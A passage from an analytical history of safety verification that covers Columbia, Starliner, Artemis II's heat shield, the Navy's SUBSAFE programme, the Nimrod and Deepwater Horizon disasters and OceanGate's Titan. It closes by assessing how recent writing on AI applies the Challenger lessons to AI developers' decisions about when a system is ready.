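The foam's density and speed were within the limits, but its volume was 400 times too large. Nobody had tested larger pieces because engineers did not believe any could hit the Orbiter. This was the problem Downer described, in which a mistaken belief also determines what people test. NASA had less excuse than Boeing with its airliner, because large pieces had been coming off the ramp since 1983.

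Crater predicted that the foam would go deeper than the tile was thick, exposing the aluminium beneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small projectiles, and because it ignored a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Both points were true, but neither showed how accurate Crater would be for a piece 400 times larger.

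The front edge of the wing was made of panels of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. For these, the team used a similar equation based on tests with small cylinders of ice. It predicted that ice would break through at angles above 15 degrees. Since foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that a panel would survive a foam strike at up to 21 degrees. No test supported that figure, which matched the angle in the team's worst scenario.

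In July 2003 investigators fired a block of foam at a real wing panel at about the speed of the strike, making a hole roughly 16 inches across. In findings published by Spaceflight Now, the Board called NASA's tools for judging debris damage, including Crater, inadequate.

### Asking for pictures of the wing

The engineers knew that their analysis was uncertain and wanted the Defense Department to photograph *Columbia*'s wing in orbit. Managers cancelled the first request that reached the department because it had not gone through "proper channels". They then asked the Debris Assessment Team to show a "mandatory need" for pictures, without explaining how. The team could not show that the wing was damaged without the pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw the same reversed burden of proof as in the *Challenger* teleconference, because the engineers "were asked to prove that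 it was unsafe to fly".

Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, had attended the readiness review that accepted the foam loss of October 2002. On 21 January she emailed that the reasoning "was lousy then and still is". But her main concern was whether the next shuttle could launch on time. She told her team that no one could do much about damage during the flight. The Board later worked out a rescue and repair scenario that might have saved the crew.

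The Debris Assessment Team reported that its Crater analysis was incomplete and uncertain. Another manager left out those doubts when summarising the work aloud for Ham's team. When Ham asked whether anyone had anything to add, the engineers did not speak up, much like the engineers at Thiokol in 1986.

### The board's comparison with Challenger

Sally Ride, who served on both the *Challenger* and *Columbia* investigations, said she heard "echoes" of *Challenger* in the second accident. In a chapter comparing the two, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board argued that NASA had come to accept foam damage as it had accepted O-ring erosion, with an experience base that stretched like "an elastic waistband" to fit each worse case.

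Some of the reforms after *Challenger* had done little to prevent this. NASA had begun sorting problems into "in-family", meaning familiar, and "out-of-family", so that new problems would get more attention, but this left less for familiar ones, including foam. Safety staff, absent from the 1986 teleconference, attended the important meetings in 2003 but, according to the Board, "simply listened and concurred".

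The *Columbia* case also differed from *Challenger*. The Board found no record of growing alarm about foam comparable to the memos that booster engineers wrote in 1985. The *Challenger* decision took one evening, while engineers across NASA discussed *Columbia* for days in loosely organised groups. Because *Columbia* was already in orbit, the cautious choice was to inspect the wing rather than decline to launch.

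Vaughan worked for the Board, which adopted much of her explanation, so the chapter is not an independent test of her theory. The chapter also says that NASA downgraded the booster joint from Criticality 1 to 1R, whereas the Rogers Commission had found old 1R labels that nobody had corrected. But even without the chapter's arguments, the history of the foam closely follows the cycle Vaughan described.

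### The reforms after 2003

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices" among the organisational causes of the accident. Its main remedy was an independent technical authority, informed by the US Navy's submarine safety programme. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would control technical requirements and any waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

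Such a body would have prevented Lawrence Mulloy from waiving his own launch constraint in 1985, and shuttle managers from deciding in 2002 that the lost foam was not an anomaly. NASA gave technical authority to its chief engineer, who exercised it through senior engineers at the centres. These engineers did not report to the managers of the programmes they reviewed.

NASA created the Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 at its Langley centre in Virginia. The new centre had its own engineers and budget, so it could run tests and analyses without depending on the project under review.

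NASA's formal dissent process gave people a way to object instead of staying silent at the end of meetings. Under NASA's rules, people can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or formally dissent. A formal dissent goes to higher managers and, if necessary, to NASA's administrator.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both went on record against the next shuttle launch because of foam on another part of the tank. Unlike in 1986, the objections reached the top of the agency, but the decision still depended on the judgement of the administrator, Michael Griffin. He heard their reasons and decided to launch, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the Orbiter. The shuttle returned safely.

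### Launching Starliner

Boeing developed Starliner under NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which pays companies to carry astronauts to the space station. NASA controlled Starliner's design less closely than it had controlled the shuttle's.

Starliner had trouble on both of its uncrewed flights. In 2019 a coding error made it burn so much fuel that it could not reach the International Space Station, and in 2022 three thrusters failed. According to the trade magazine Aerospace America, Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, said that investigators of these flights had often stopped before finding the cause or had accepted a fault as an "unexplained anomaly".

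In May 2024, after a faulty rocket valve delayed Starliner's first flight with a crew, engineers found helium leaking from the capsule's service module, which holds most of its thrusters. Helium pushes propellant to the thrusters. Replacing the suspect seal would have meant taking Starliner off its rocket. Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, told reporters that the leak was small and stable, and that the spacecraft could handle a leak 100 times worse or several more leaks.

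Stich's argument was stronger in one way than Thiokol's calculations of O-ring erosion, because it directly addressed whether Starliner would have enough helium. But engineers had treated the leak as a fault in one seal. Starliner launched on 5 June 2024 with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard, and seven of its eight helium manifolds, or supply lines, leaked during the mission. SpaceQ (2026) reports that the investigation identified the probable cause as a seal material that the oxidizer degraded, along with O-rings that fitted their grooves poorly. If all the seals shared these weaknesses, one leak was a reason to expect more. The helium still lasted, so the margin was large enough on this flight.

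Engineers also discovered just before launch that the propulsion system did not meet a basic requirement to be able to bring the capsule out of orbit after any two failures. The flaw dated from early in Starliner's development. NASA and Boeing worked out a backup procedure and went ahead with the launch.

The thrusters turned out to be more dangerous than the helium. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reported that tests before the 2019 flight had shown the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits. NASA accepted this risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", according to the investigators. By then, NASA had known for about five years that flight conditions might fall outside the tested range, and three thrusters had already failed on the previous flight.

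### Bringing it home empty

Five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the station, and for a time the crew and controllers could not fully control its movement. They recovered four of the thrusters and docked.

In July, engineers at White Sands in New Mexico fired a thruster on the ground. NASA (2024) reported that the tests copied the conditions from undocking to the burn that would bring the capsule out of orbit, and included more stressful cases. Engineers then took the thruster apart. They suspected that heat had deformed a Teflon part in a valve, restricting the flow of propellant, but could not predict how the thrusters would perform during the return to Earth.

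On 24 August NASA announced that Wilmore and Williams would return in SpaceX's Crew Dragon. The agency said that the remaining uncertainty and the lack of agreement among its experts did not meet its standards for carrying people. Boeing had maintained that Starliner was safe. NASA treated the lack of proof of safety as a reason not to fly the crew, as it should have done in 1986. The choice was easier than in 2003 because the crew could wait on the station and another company could bring them home.

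Starliner landed safely without its crew in September. During the descent, a thruster in the crew capsule failed, leaving only one to control rotation about one axis. The Space Review reported that anyone aboard would have died if the second thruster had also failed. The leading theory was that corrosion caused the failure, a different problem from the one in the service module that engineers had spent the summer testing.

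### What the Starliner investigation found

NASA released its investigators' report in February 2026. It classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because the crew had lost control of the spacecraft near the station and because of the cost.

The investigators named three root causes. NASA's "hands-off approach" had left it without enough knowledge of the spacecraft. Boeing's poor systems engineering had let thrusters operate outside their qualified range. The Commercial Crew Program had accepted more risk because it so wanted two working providers. Joey Roulette of Reuters reported that officials were reluctant to challenge Boeing's interpretations because they worried the company would leave the program.

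The investigators also conducted 66 interviews, in which some staff said that during the debate over the return, they felt they had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. One compared arguing the opposing case to "pushing a rock uphill". Launch dates had repeatedly slipped by small steps, so for 41 months of the five years before the flight, the team was less than six months from a planned launch.

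These interviews record how people experienced the meetings but do not show that any manager formally changed the standard of proof. Isaacman, who released the report, was also judging his predecessors' decisions. He had long criticized Boeing and had paid for two private flights with its competitor, SpaceX. But he also blamed NASA. In a letter quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), he said that the agency had approved variances, or departures from its requirements, from the beginning and had not fully understood how inadequately Boeing had qualified its hardware.

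The investigation suggests that a formal process for dissent was not enough to make people feel they could disagree. Yet NASA chose the safer return, so the disagreement affected the outcome. Isaacman said NASA would not fly another crew on Starliner until engineers had found and corrected the causes and fully qualified the propulsion system. NASA had not required this before launching Wilmore and Williams.

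### Why Artemis I's heat shield lost material

The Orion capsule carries astronauts to the Moon and back in NASA's Artemis programme. Its heat shield is made of Avcoat, a material that chars and erodes during re-entry, carrying heat away. On Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022, charred pieces broke off in more than 100 places. NASA stressed that a significant amount of Avcoat remained, but its inspector general warned that the same problem on a later flight could destroy the capsule or kill its crew, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA’s Orion Capsule Heat Shield Wore Away in More Than 100 Places*.

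Besides the shield problem, *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit*, a 2024 audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General, described unexpected melting of bolts between the capsule and its service module, and 24 faults in the power system. NASA altered the bolts and added heat protection around them.

In December 2024 NASA announced why Orion's heat shield had cracked on Artemis I. The capsule had made a "skip" re-entry, dipping into the atmosphere and rising again before its final descent. Between the dips, heat kept producing gas inside the shield's Avcoat material, but the outer layer charred too slowly to let the gas escape. Pressure built up until pieces cracked and broke off.

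Ground tests before Artemis I missed the heat shield cracking because they used higher heating rates than the shield experienced in flight. The stronger heating formed a porous char that let gas escape, so the material didn't crack. After the flight, engineers reproduced the cracking in arc jets, which blast samples with extremely hot gas. They ran more than 100 tests, and an independent review team agreed with their explanation.

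### Flying the same design on a new path

NASA decided to keep the heat shield design for Artemis II, the first Orion flight with a crew, and change the re-entry path. The capsule would descend faster and more steeply, leaving less time for gas to build up. Scientific American's *40 years after Challenger disaster, NASA faces safety fears on Artemis II* (2026) reported that NASA had rejected a redesign as too slow and a flight test of the new path as too expensive.

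Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher who flew on the first shuttle mission after *Columbia*, called the decision "playing Russian roulette" with the crew's lives, according to Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*. Feynman had compared flying with eroded O-rings to the same game. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered the comparison unfair to the shuttle's managers, because people who play Russian roulette know they may die, while the managers had believed the flights were safe. NASA's leaders in 2026 knew the shield had a serious flaw, but they thought they had found a way to avoid its effects.

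The managers who approved the heat shield for a crewed flight had a much better case than the booster managers of 1985. Engineers had explained the damage, reproduced it in the laboratory and changed the conditions that caused it before a crew flew, whereas Thiokol and Marshall had kept launching crews while they looked for a solution. But arc jets test samples, not a whole shield on a returning spacecraft, and NASA had drawn wrong conclusions about this material from earlier ground tests. Only an uncrewed flight could have tested the whole shield on the new return path before astronauts relied on it. NASA decided against one because of its cost, which has no bearing on whether the evidence was sufficient.

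### What the safe return showed

Artemis II's four astronauts splashed down in the Pacific on 10 April 2026. NASA (2026) reported that Orion entered the atmosphere within one mile per hour of the predicted speed and landed 2.9 miles from its target. NASA studied divers' photographs and inspected the capsule aboard the recovery ship, then said that the heat shield had "performed as expected, with no unusual conditions identified" (Gizmodo, *So How Did Artemis 2’s Heat Shield Hold Up?*).

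Those inspections could not show everything inside the material. Ken Kremer, a space analyst, told the Florida television station WFTV that the shield looked great, "but that's not sufficient", and that engineers needed X-rays and other measurements. FOX 35 Orlando's *How did Artemis II's heat shield perform?* reported that NASA planned to sample and X-ray the shield at Marshall over the summer. NASA had already decided to modify the design for later flights.

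The safe landing by itself is weak evidence about the risk. The calculation that gave an upper bound of 11.7 percent for the shuttle's first 24 flights gives an upper bound of 95 percent after one success. Even if Camarda's comparison had been literally correct, the crew would have had a five in six chance of surviving.

The shield's condition is better evidence than the crew's survival, because NASA had predicted that the new path would prevent the damage. The first inspections matched that prediction, which supports NASA's explanation of the cracking. Clean O-rings after a cold launch would have supported Thiokol's managers in the same way, but only for that temperature and set of joints. Inspecting one shield cannot show how much the next might vary or how close this one came to cracking.

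The inspection also cannot show whether NASA was right to put people aboard, because that depends on the evidence it had before launch. Engineers had good evidence for the cause and the remedy, but none from a full-size shield on the new path. People who thought this was enough in January 2026 could reasonably feel more confident in April. Those who had wanted an uncrewed test first could still object that the first such test had carried a crew. A safe landing does not prove that the risk was acceptable, since Starliner's capsule also landed safely in 2024 with only one thruster left where it should have had two.

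## Verification in other hazardous technologies, 1963 to 2025

When the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority for NASA, it drew on a US Navy programme that had certified submarines for 40 years. That programme is the best available test of whether independent certification works. Three later disasters, involving a British patrol aircraft, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico and a passenger submersible, show how people came to trust dangerous machines without good evidence that they were safe.

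### SUBSAFE and the loss of Thresher

The nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off New England on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction of the accident. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. Ice then blocked the compressed-air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks, so *Thresher* could not rise.

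The submarine *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, inspectors examined 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the work did not delay the ship. Of those, 14 percent were substandard. If the other joints were no better, more than 400 were substandard when it went to sea. The inspectors had found the problem before the dive, but the schedule limited how far they could pursue it.

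The Navy created its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, less than two months later. Its only aims are to keep water out of a submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor, and SUBSAFE does not address whether a submarine can complete its mission. Navy diagrams mark every part that matters for watertightness and recovery, and strict rules apply to all work on those parts.

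Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as weld records and pressure-test results, signed by the people who did the work. Without it, Sullivan testified, there is "no basis for certification, no matter who did the work". To keep the evidence up to date, anyone who opens a certified system for repair must document that they restored it properly, and crews and shipyards repeat certain inspections at fixed intervals to look for wear.

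Auditors check a sample of the records and installed equipment on each submarine before its sea trials. They also audit the working practices of every organisation involved, including contractors and Navy headquarters.

Three separate offices share authority. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the requirements and approves exceptions, and a safety office runs the audits. The programme manager presents the evidence for certification to the other two, and any of the three can stop the process. At Marshall, by contrast, Lawrence Mulloy both managed the booster project and waived its launch constraint.

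SUBSAFE began long before the shuttle flew, but the two programmes later influenced each other. By 1985 Navy audits were finding discrepancies in submarine work, and a group of senior engineers began a review. Sullivan said the loss of *Challenger* "added impetus" to it. The reviewers found that past success had made people complacent, and that some had begun to treat requirements as goals. By 2003 the submarine force's annual safety training covered *Challenger* as well as *Thresher*. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) records that the agency started studying SUBSAFE in August 2002, five months before *Columbia*'s last launch.

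From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which was not SUBSAFE-certified and sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. Rear Admiral Orzalli, a former chairman of the programme's oversight committee, later wrote that the Navy had not lost a certified submarine in the programme's first 50 years.

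At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines between 1963 and 2003, so luck is a poor explanation for the improvement. But the earlier period included two world wars and much older designs, and losses per year are not adjusted for the number of submarines at sea. The Navy also introduced most of SUBSAFE's measures together, so researchers cannot tell from the record which of them saved lives.

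The evidence for the audits is more specific. In the mid-1980s they found that standards were slipping, even though no certified submarine had sunk. NASA also had an unbroken record of safe shuttle flights at the time, but no outside body with similar powers was checking the practices behind it.

### The Nimrod's safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In principle, it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to operate the system, as NASA's rules had done. Britain's armed forces began to require safety cases in 2002.

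On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The British government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) explained that the aircraft already had a safety case. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn it up, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

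The safety case missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. A duct carrying very hot air from the engines ran through a compartment that also contained fuel pipes. Fuel that leaked from a pipe, or overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, could reach the duct and ignite. Haddon-Cave traced the danger to design flaws introduced with the original hot-air duct around 1969, a supplementary air-conditioning pack around 1979, and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment around 1989. BAE's analysis also left about 40 percent of the hazards it listed "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", so the evidence for much of the safety case was unfinished.

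There were warnings from other aircraft. A hot-air duct failed on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, nobody considered what this serious incident meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case. Fuel leaks on Harriers and Tornados, which had similar features, did not prompt a fresh look at the Nimrod either.

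Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", in a summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which turned the work into a "tickbox" exercise. Thirty years of flying showed that such fires were rare, but could not show that the aircraft had no serious fire hazard, just as 24 safe shuttle flights could not show that the booster joint was sound.

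He also concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. This is plausible because anyone could have inspected the duct and the pipes, but he made that judgement when investigators already knew from the fire where to look.

Haddon-Cave compared the Nimrod with the shuttle, though mainly with *Columbia*. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* reported his finding that both accidents developed over a long time, while people recorded strong warning signs and then explained them away. The article connected this with "normalisation of deviance", Diane Vaughan's term from her study of *Challenger*. The comparison fits the Nimrod's fuel leaks better than its safety case. NASA's engineers knew that foam was hitting the Orbiter and misjudged the danger, whereas those who prepared the Nimrod's safety case failed to recognise the critical combination of fuel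 and heat.

Safety cases are vulnerable to this kind of failure because the people who write them usually know from the start which conclusion they are expected to reach. A hazard that nobody has thought of leaves no visible gap in the argument. Haddon-Cave proposed calling the documents "risk cases", and Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists his six principles for them: they should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) compared building a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on attitude.

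A shorter document written by more committed people would be easier to check, but it could still leave out the duct. Someone also has to search for hazards the authors missed, and the Nimrod's independent adviser did not do that effectively.

### The pressure test on Deepwater Horizon

On the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*, the crew carried out a suitable test, got a clear warning and accepted a bad explanation for it.

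On 20 April 2010 a drilling crew was preparing to leave a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico so that another rig could take over later. The weight of the drilling mud had been holding back the oil and gas. The crew planned to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater, so a cement seal at the bottom would then have to hold them back. A negative-pressure test simulates that step. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well and watches for fluid coming in. If the cement is sound, nothing flows and the pressure does not build up again.

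For the test, the crew pumped seawater down the drill pipe and closed a rubber seal around it at the seabed to isolate the well from the mud above. The drill pipe and a narrower pipe called the kill line both connected the space below the seal to the rig. Both contained seawater, so their pressures should have matched, according to testimony in *Appendix G*, published by BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator.

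emptywheel's *BP Fixed a Negative Pressure Test Before the Well Blew* (2010) quotes a memo by congressional staff on the results of negative pressure tests at BP's well before the blowout. James Dupree, a BP executive, told the staff that a first test at about 5 p.m. had been "not satisfactory". He also called another test unsatisfactory, in which the drill pipe showed 1,400 psi and the kill line showed zero.

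BP's supervisors on the rig decided to rely on the kill line. They watched it for 30 minutes, saw no flow, and declared the test a success at about 7:55 p.m. The drilling crew, who worked for the rig's owner, Transocean, agreed, although the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi. In 2014 a federal court found that they should have realized from the readings that the well might be open to the reservoir, "or at least that the test had failed", according to *Deepwater Horizon Retrospective, Part II*, an account of the ruling by the law firm Morrow & Sheppard.

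The supervisors later said a Transocean crew member had attributed the 1,400 psi to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud pressed down on the rubber seal and squeezed the fluid underneath. In *Deepwater Horizon*, a thread on an online forum for mariners, one participant had never heard the term but matched it to a well-control manual's description of mud pressing on a closed seal.

The mud's pressure on the seal could not explain the readings. Fluid squeezed from above would have raised the pressure in both pipes, and the pressure should have stayed down once the crew released it, but it kept coming back. More likely, the well was leaking and something had blocked the kill line, perhaps the thick fluid the crew had used to keep the mud and seawater apart. A blocked line could read zero whether or not the cement was holding.

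About two hours after the supervisors accepted the test, gas exploded on the rig. Eleven people died. The well leaked for 87 days, according to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says*.

Neither federal rules nor the companies' own procedures specified how to interpret the test, so the supervisors could decide which gauge to believe after seeing both. The panel that oversaw the shuttle's redesigned booster had asked for written pass criteria before each major test to prevent such after-the-fact choices. Under a written rule that both pipes must show zero, this test would have failed, provided that somebody on the rig was willing to enforce the rule. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) used the mismatched readings as a case study in non-technical skills, such as communication and decision-making.

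The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill drew on the shuttle accidents only for a general point in its opening pages, where it quoted the *Columbia* board's remark that "complex systems almost always fail in complex ways". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report* also notes this quotation. The pressure test more closely resembles the 1977 booster test, after which Thiokol questioned the measurements that contradicted its prediction.

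### Titan's untested hull

OceanGate, a Washington State company, took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible called *Titan*. On 18 June 2023, *Titan* imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres, killing five people, including Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, who was piloting it. Deep-diving submersibles usually have steel or titanium hulls, but *Titan*'s hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends. No country had registered the vessel, and no classification society (a body that inspects and certifies ships) had approved it.

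The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) traces the weak evidence back to 2015. OceanGate tested four one-third-scale models of its first hull, and all four failed before reaching the pressure at the target depth of 4,500 metres. Its engineering director wanted to test another model, with titanium ends, but the company refused and built the full-size hull. In December 2018 Rush dived alone in it to 3,939 metres, and OceanGate announced that the dive had completely validated its engineering. Less than six months later, a pilot found a crack about four feet long in the hull.

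OceanGate then built a second hull. A scale model of it wrinkled during manufacture and collapsed at a pressure equivalent to a depth of about 3,000 metres. To reduce wrinkling, the company made the full-size hull in five layers, curing each before adding the next, but it never tested a scale model made this way. The finished hull survived five pressure cycles in a test tank, the highest equivalent to 4,200 metres, about 9 percent deeper than the *Titanic*. These tests showed that the hull could survive a few dives, but not how many more it would survive.

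Collier Aerospace, an engineering firm, calculated that the carbon fibre in OceanGate's hull was between 4.6 and 8.2 times as strong as it needed to be at 4,500 metres. But Collier used material properties that OceanGate had supplied and never confirmed by testing. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* also found that nobody had checked the finished cylinder's properties against the values in the design. When Collier adjusted its model to match the collapse of one scale hull, the model still could not predict when the next would collapse.

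### Warnings in the monitoring data

OceanGate relied on sensors to make up for the missing tests. Acoustic sensors monitored the hull for the sound of breaking fibres, and strain gauges measured its deformation. Rush set the acoustic warning thresholds himself, and none of his employees could explain to investigators how he had chosen them. The U.S. Coast Guard found no dive that OceanGate had ended because of a warning. An engineer from the University of Washington testified that the data could help the company decide, between dives, whether to inspect or retire the hull, but that the system was not designed to predict a sudden collapse.

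On 15 July 2022, as *Titan* neared the surface at the end of its eightieth dive, people aboard and in a nearby boat heard a loud bang. The acoustic sensors recorded a large burst at that moment, and the strain readings jumped. Rush said the hull had probably shifted in its frame, and *Titan* dived to the *Titanic* again four days later.

Before the bang, the hull's strain changed linearly with depth. On the next three dives, the plot of strain against depth curved near the surface, a sign that the hull had become less stiff. OceanGate had plotted strain against time, which hid the change. It was obvious when investigators plotted strain against depth, and the Coast Guard concluded that layers of the hull had separated. The US transport accident investigator, NTSB (2025), also criticised the company's analysis of its sensor data.

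This data strongly resembles the O-ring records, although the Coast Guard did not mention the shuttle in its analysis. Thiokol and NASA also had measurements that nobody had arranged to show the pattern. OceanGate had less excuse, because it already had all the numbers and did not need to reconstruct past temperatures.

The exact cause of the implosion is less certain than the damage. Investigators could not recover the sensor data from 2023. The Coast Guard thought the weakened hull had most likely buckled after a winter outdoors and a long tow across the Atlantic damaged it further, but a glued joint may have failed first.

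### Dissent at OceanGate

In January 2018, David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, listed 26 components of the first *Titan* that needed attention and asked for more tests of the hull. Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* quotes Rush as replying at a meeting the next day that "there has to be some confidence in senior management". OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later.

Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency, and OceanGate sued him. The agency, which had a backlog, never began its investigation, and he withdrew the complaint that December. More than 20 submersible specialists signed a letter urging Rush to follow industry practice. In 2019 the company's engineering director refused to approve the first hull for dives to the *Titanic*. He was right about the hull, but Rush fired him after the crack ended that year's expedition.

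Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, who then stopped objecting, while people who kept objecting at OceanGate lost their jobs. Nobody outside OceanGate had to approve the next dive. Rush was the chief executive and often the pilot, and he also decided what counted as a warning. SUBSAFE requires the certifying official to discuss and resolve dissenting opinions before a submarine can go to sea.

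Rush argued that classification societies held back innovation. No recognised standard approved carbon-fibre hulls for submersibles. The Coast Guard thought the material could still be acceptable, but that a new material called for more testing. In 2020 OceanGate paid NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center for help with making carbon-fibre cylinders. NASA's engineers recommended testing small samples of the material before building a full-size hull, but OceanGate did not do so.

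### Which safeguards have a record

Independent certification has the strongest record of any safeguard in these cases. SUBSAFE's results support it, and the Coast Guard found that the established rules for deep-sea vessels had helped give commercial submersibles a strong safety record before *Titan*. Neither record comes from a controlled comparison, and operators who seek certification may already be more careful. The Nimrod case shows that appointing an independent adviser is not enough. The Navy's reviewers can inspect the hardware, demand the original records and refuse to certify a submarine.

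The case for setting pass criteria in advance rests more on reasoning than on a track record. *Deepwater Horizon* shows how people can misread a test without such criteria, but not how often crews do better with written ones. The Nimrod shows only that an aircraft can have both a bad safety case and a fatal hazard. Judging the method fairly would also require counting the hazards that other safety cases uncovered in time.

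Accident reports are a biased sample, because investigators rarely examine an organisation as closely when nothing has gone wrong. In the 1980s, however, the Navy reviewed a programme that had not lost a certified submarine, and found complacency and loosened standards much like those investigators found at NASA. Such faults can therefore persist for years without a disaster, and finding them after an accident does not by itself prove that they caused it.

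## The Challenger comparison in writing on AI, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, several writers have warned that AI companies may be repeating NASA's mistakes in deciding when a system is ready. Most write about large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and *agents*, which are models that can act on a computer, such as by running code or sending messages. The writers draw different lessons from *Challenger*, and the history of the accident supports some better than others.

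### Accidents without a race

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, used *Challenger* to argue that skilled people with good intentions can still cause a disaster. It noted that the space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by January 1986, yet NASA still lost a shuttle through errors of judgement and insufficient precautions. If the paper is right, ending competition between AI companies or countries, which many people blame for AI's risks, would not by itself make AI safe. The paper added that people understand AI far less well than rockets or nuclear reactors, and that the AI industry's standards are much looser.

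The history only partly fits this argument. NASA was not racing a rival to the Moon, but it was trying to reach 24 flights a year. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats the wish to launch quickly as a "misaligned" goal and claims that NASA would have fixed the O-rings without it. The paper quotes a finding that the drive for 24 flights "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations" and attributes it to the Rogers Commission, but the words come from the House committee.

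The Center's conclusion holds if competition means only rivalry with others. But NASA put itself under pressure with its own schedule, and an AI developer with no competitors could do the same. Because NASA was under pressure, the *Challenger* disaster cannot show what happens to an organisation under none.

### Culture and the power to object

In early 2024, a former spacecraft test engineer wrote *Reflections on safety* for OECD.AI, the AI policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The engineer had been at a launch console when an uncrewed supply rocket exploded, and by then worked on risk standards for AI. The article described three faults at NASA that AI developers might share: putting schedule before safety, not fully understanding the system, and a weak safety culture. It also compared earlier estimates of the shuttle's risk with its final record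 of two losses in 135 missions. That is 1 in 67.5, much closer to the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 than to the managers' 1 in 100,000.

The article relied on Feynman's remark that a danger may cause a catastrophe next time even if it hasn't before, unless people completely understand it. Language models often behave in unexpected ways that nobody can fully explain. The engineer therefore wanted more investment in designs that developers could prove safe, and recommended the Navy's SUBSAFE programme as a model of safety culture.

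Complete understanding is a very demanding standard. The panel that oversaw the redesigned booster accepted "a reasonable basis" for believing in the repair, and a literal reading of Feynman would rule out almost every language model. SUBSAFE is also harder to copy than the article suggests, because it relies on diagrams of a submarine's critical parts, and nobody can draw such a diagram for a language model. An AI company might therefore adopt the Navy's questioning attitude and still have little for a certifier to inspect.

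In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a model's performance), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) doubt that an organisation can install a safety culture the way it installs software. They argue that safety depends on the whole arrangement of people, incentives and machines, so a model's test scores cannot establish it. They use *Challenger* mainly to show what dissenters need. Thiokol's engineers were free to object but could not make their objection count. Kroll and colleagues want dissenters to have protected channels and real influence, and organisations to agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive. They also cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues saw the role as a formality.

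This closely matches the teleconference of 27 January 1986. If a rule had barred launches below the tested temperature range, Roger Boisjoly would not have had to win an argument against launching. Kroll and colleagues also draw the lesson that safe components do not guarantee a safe system, for which they mostly use the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. *Challenger* is a weaker example of this lesson because the booster joint was itself unsafe, and cold tests of a realistic joint could have exposed the problem. The accident therefore also supports testing parts thoroughly, which Kroll and colleagues accept is necessary but think AI researchers rely on too much.

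### Apollo as the better example

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an essay posted to an online forum in April 2026, contrasts *Challenger* with NASA's Moon landings. It argues that each Apollo mission had to meet defined criteria before the next could go ahead, that separate organisations checked the contractors' work, and that NASA stopped for 20 months after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. It claims that this care helped NASA reach the Moon.

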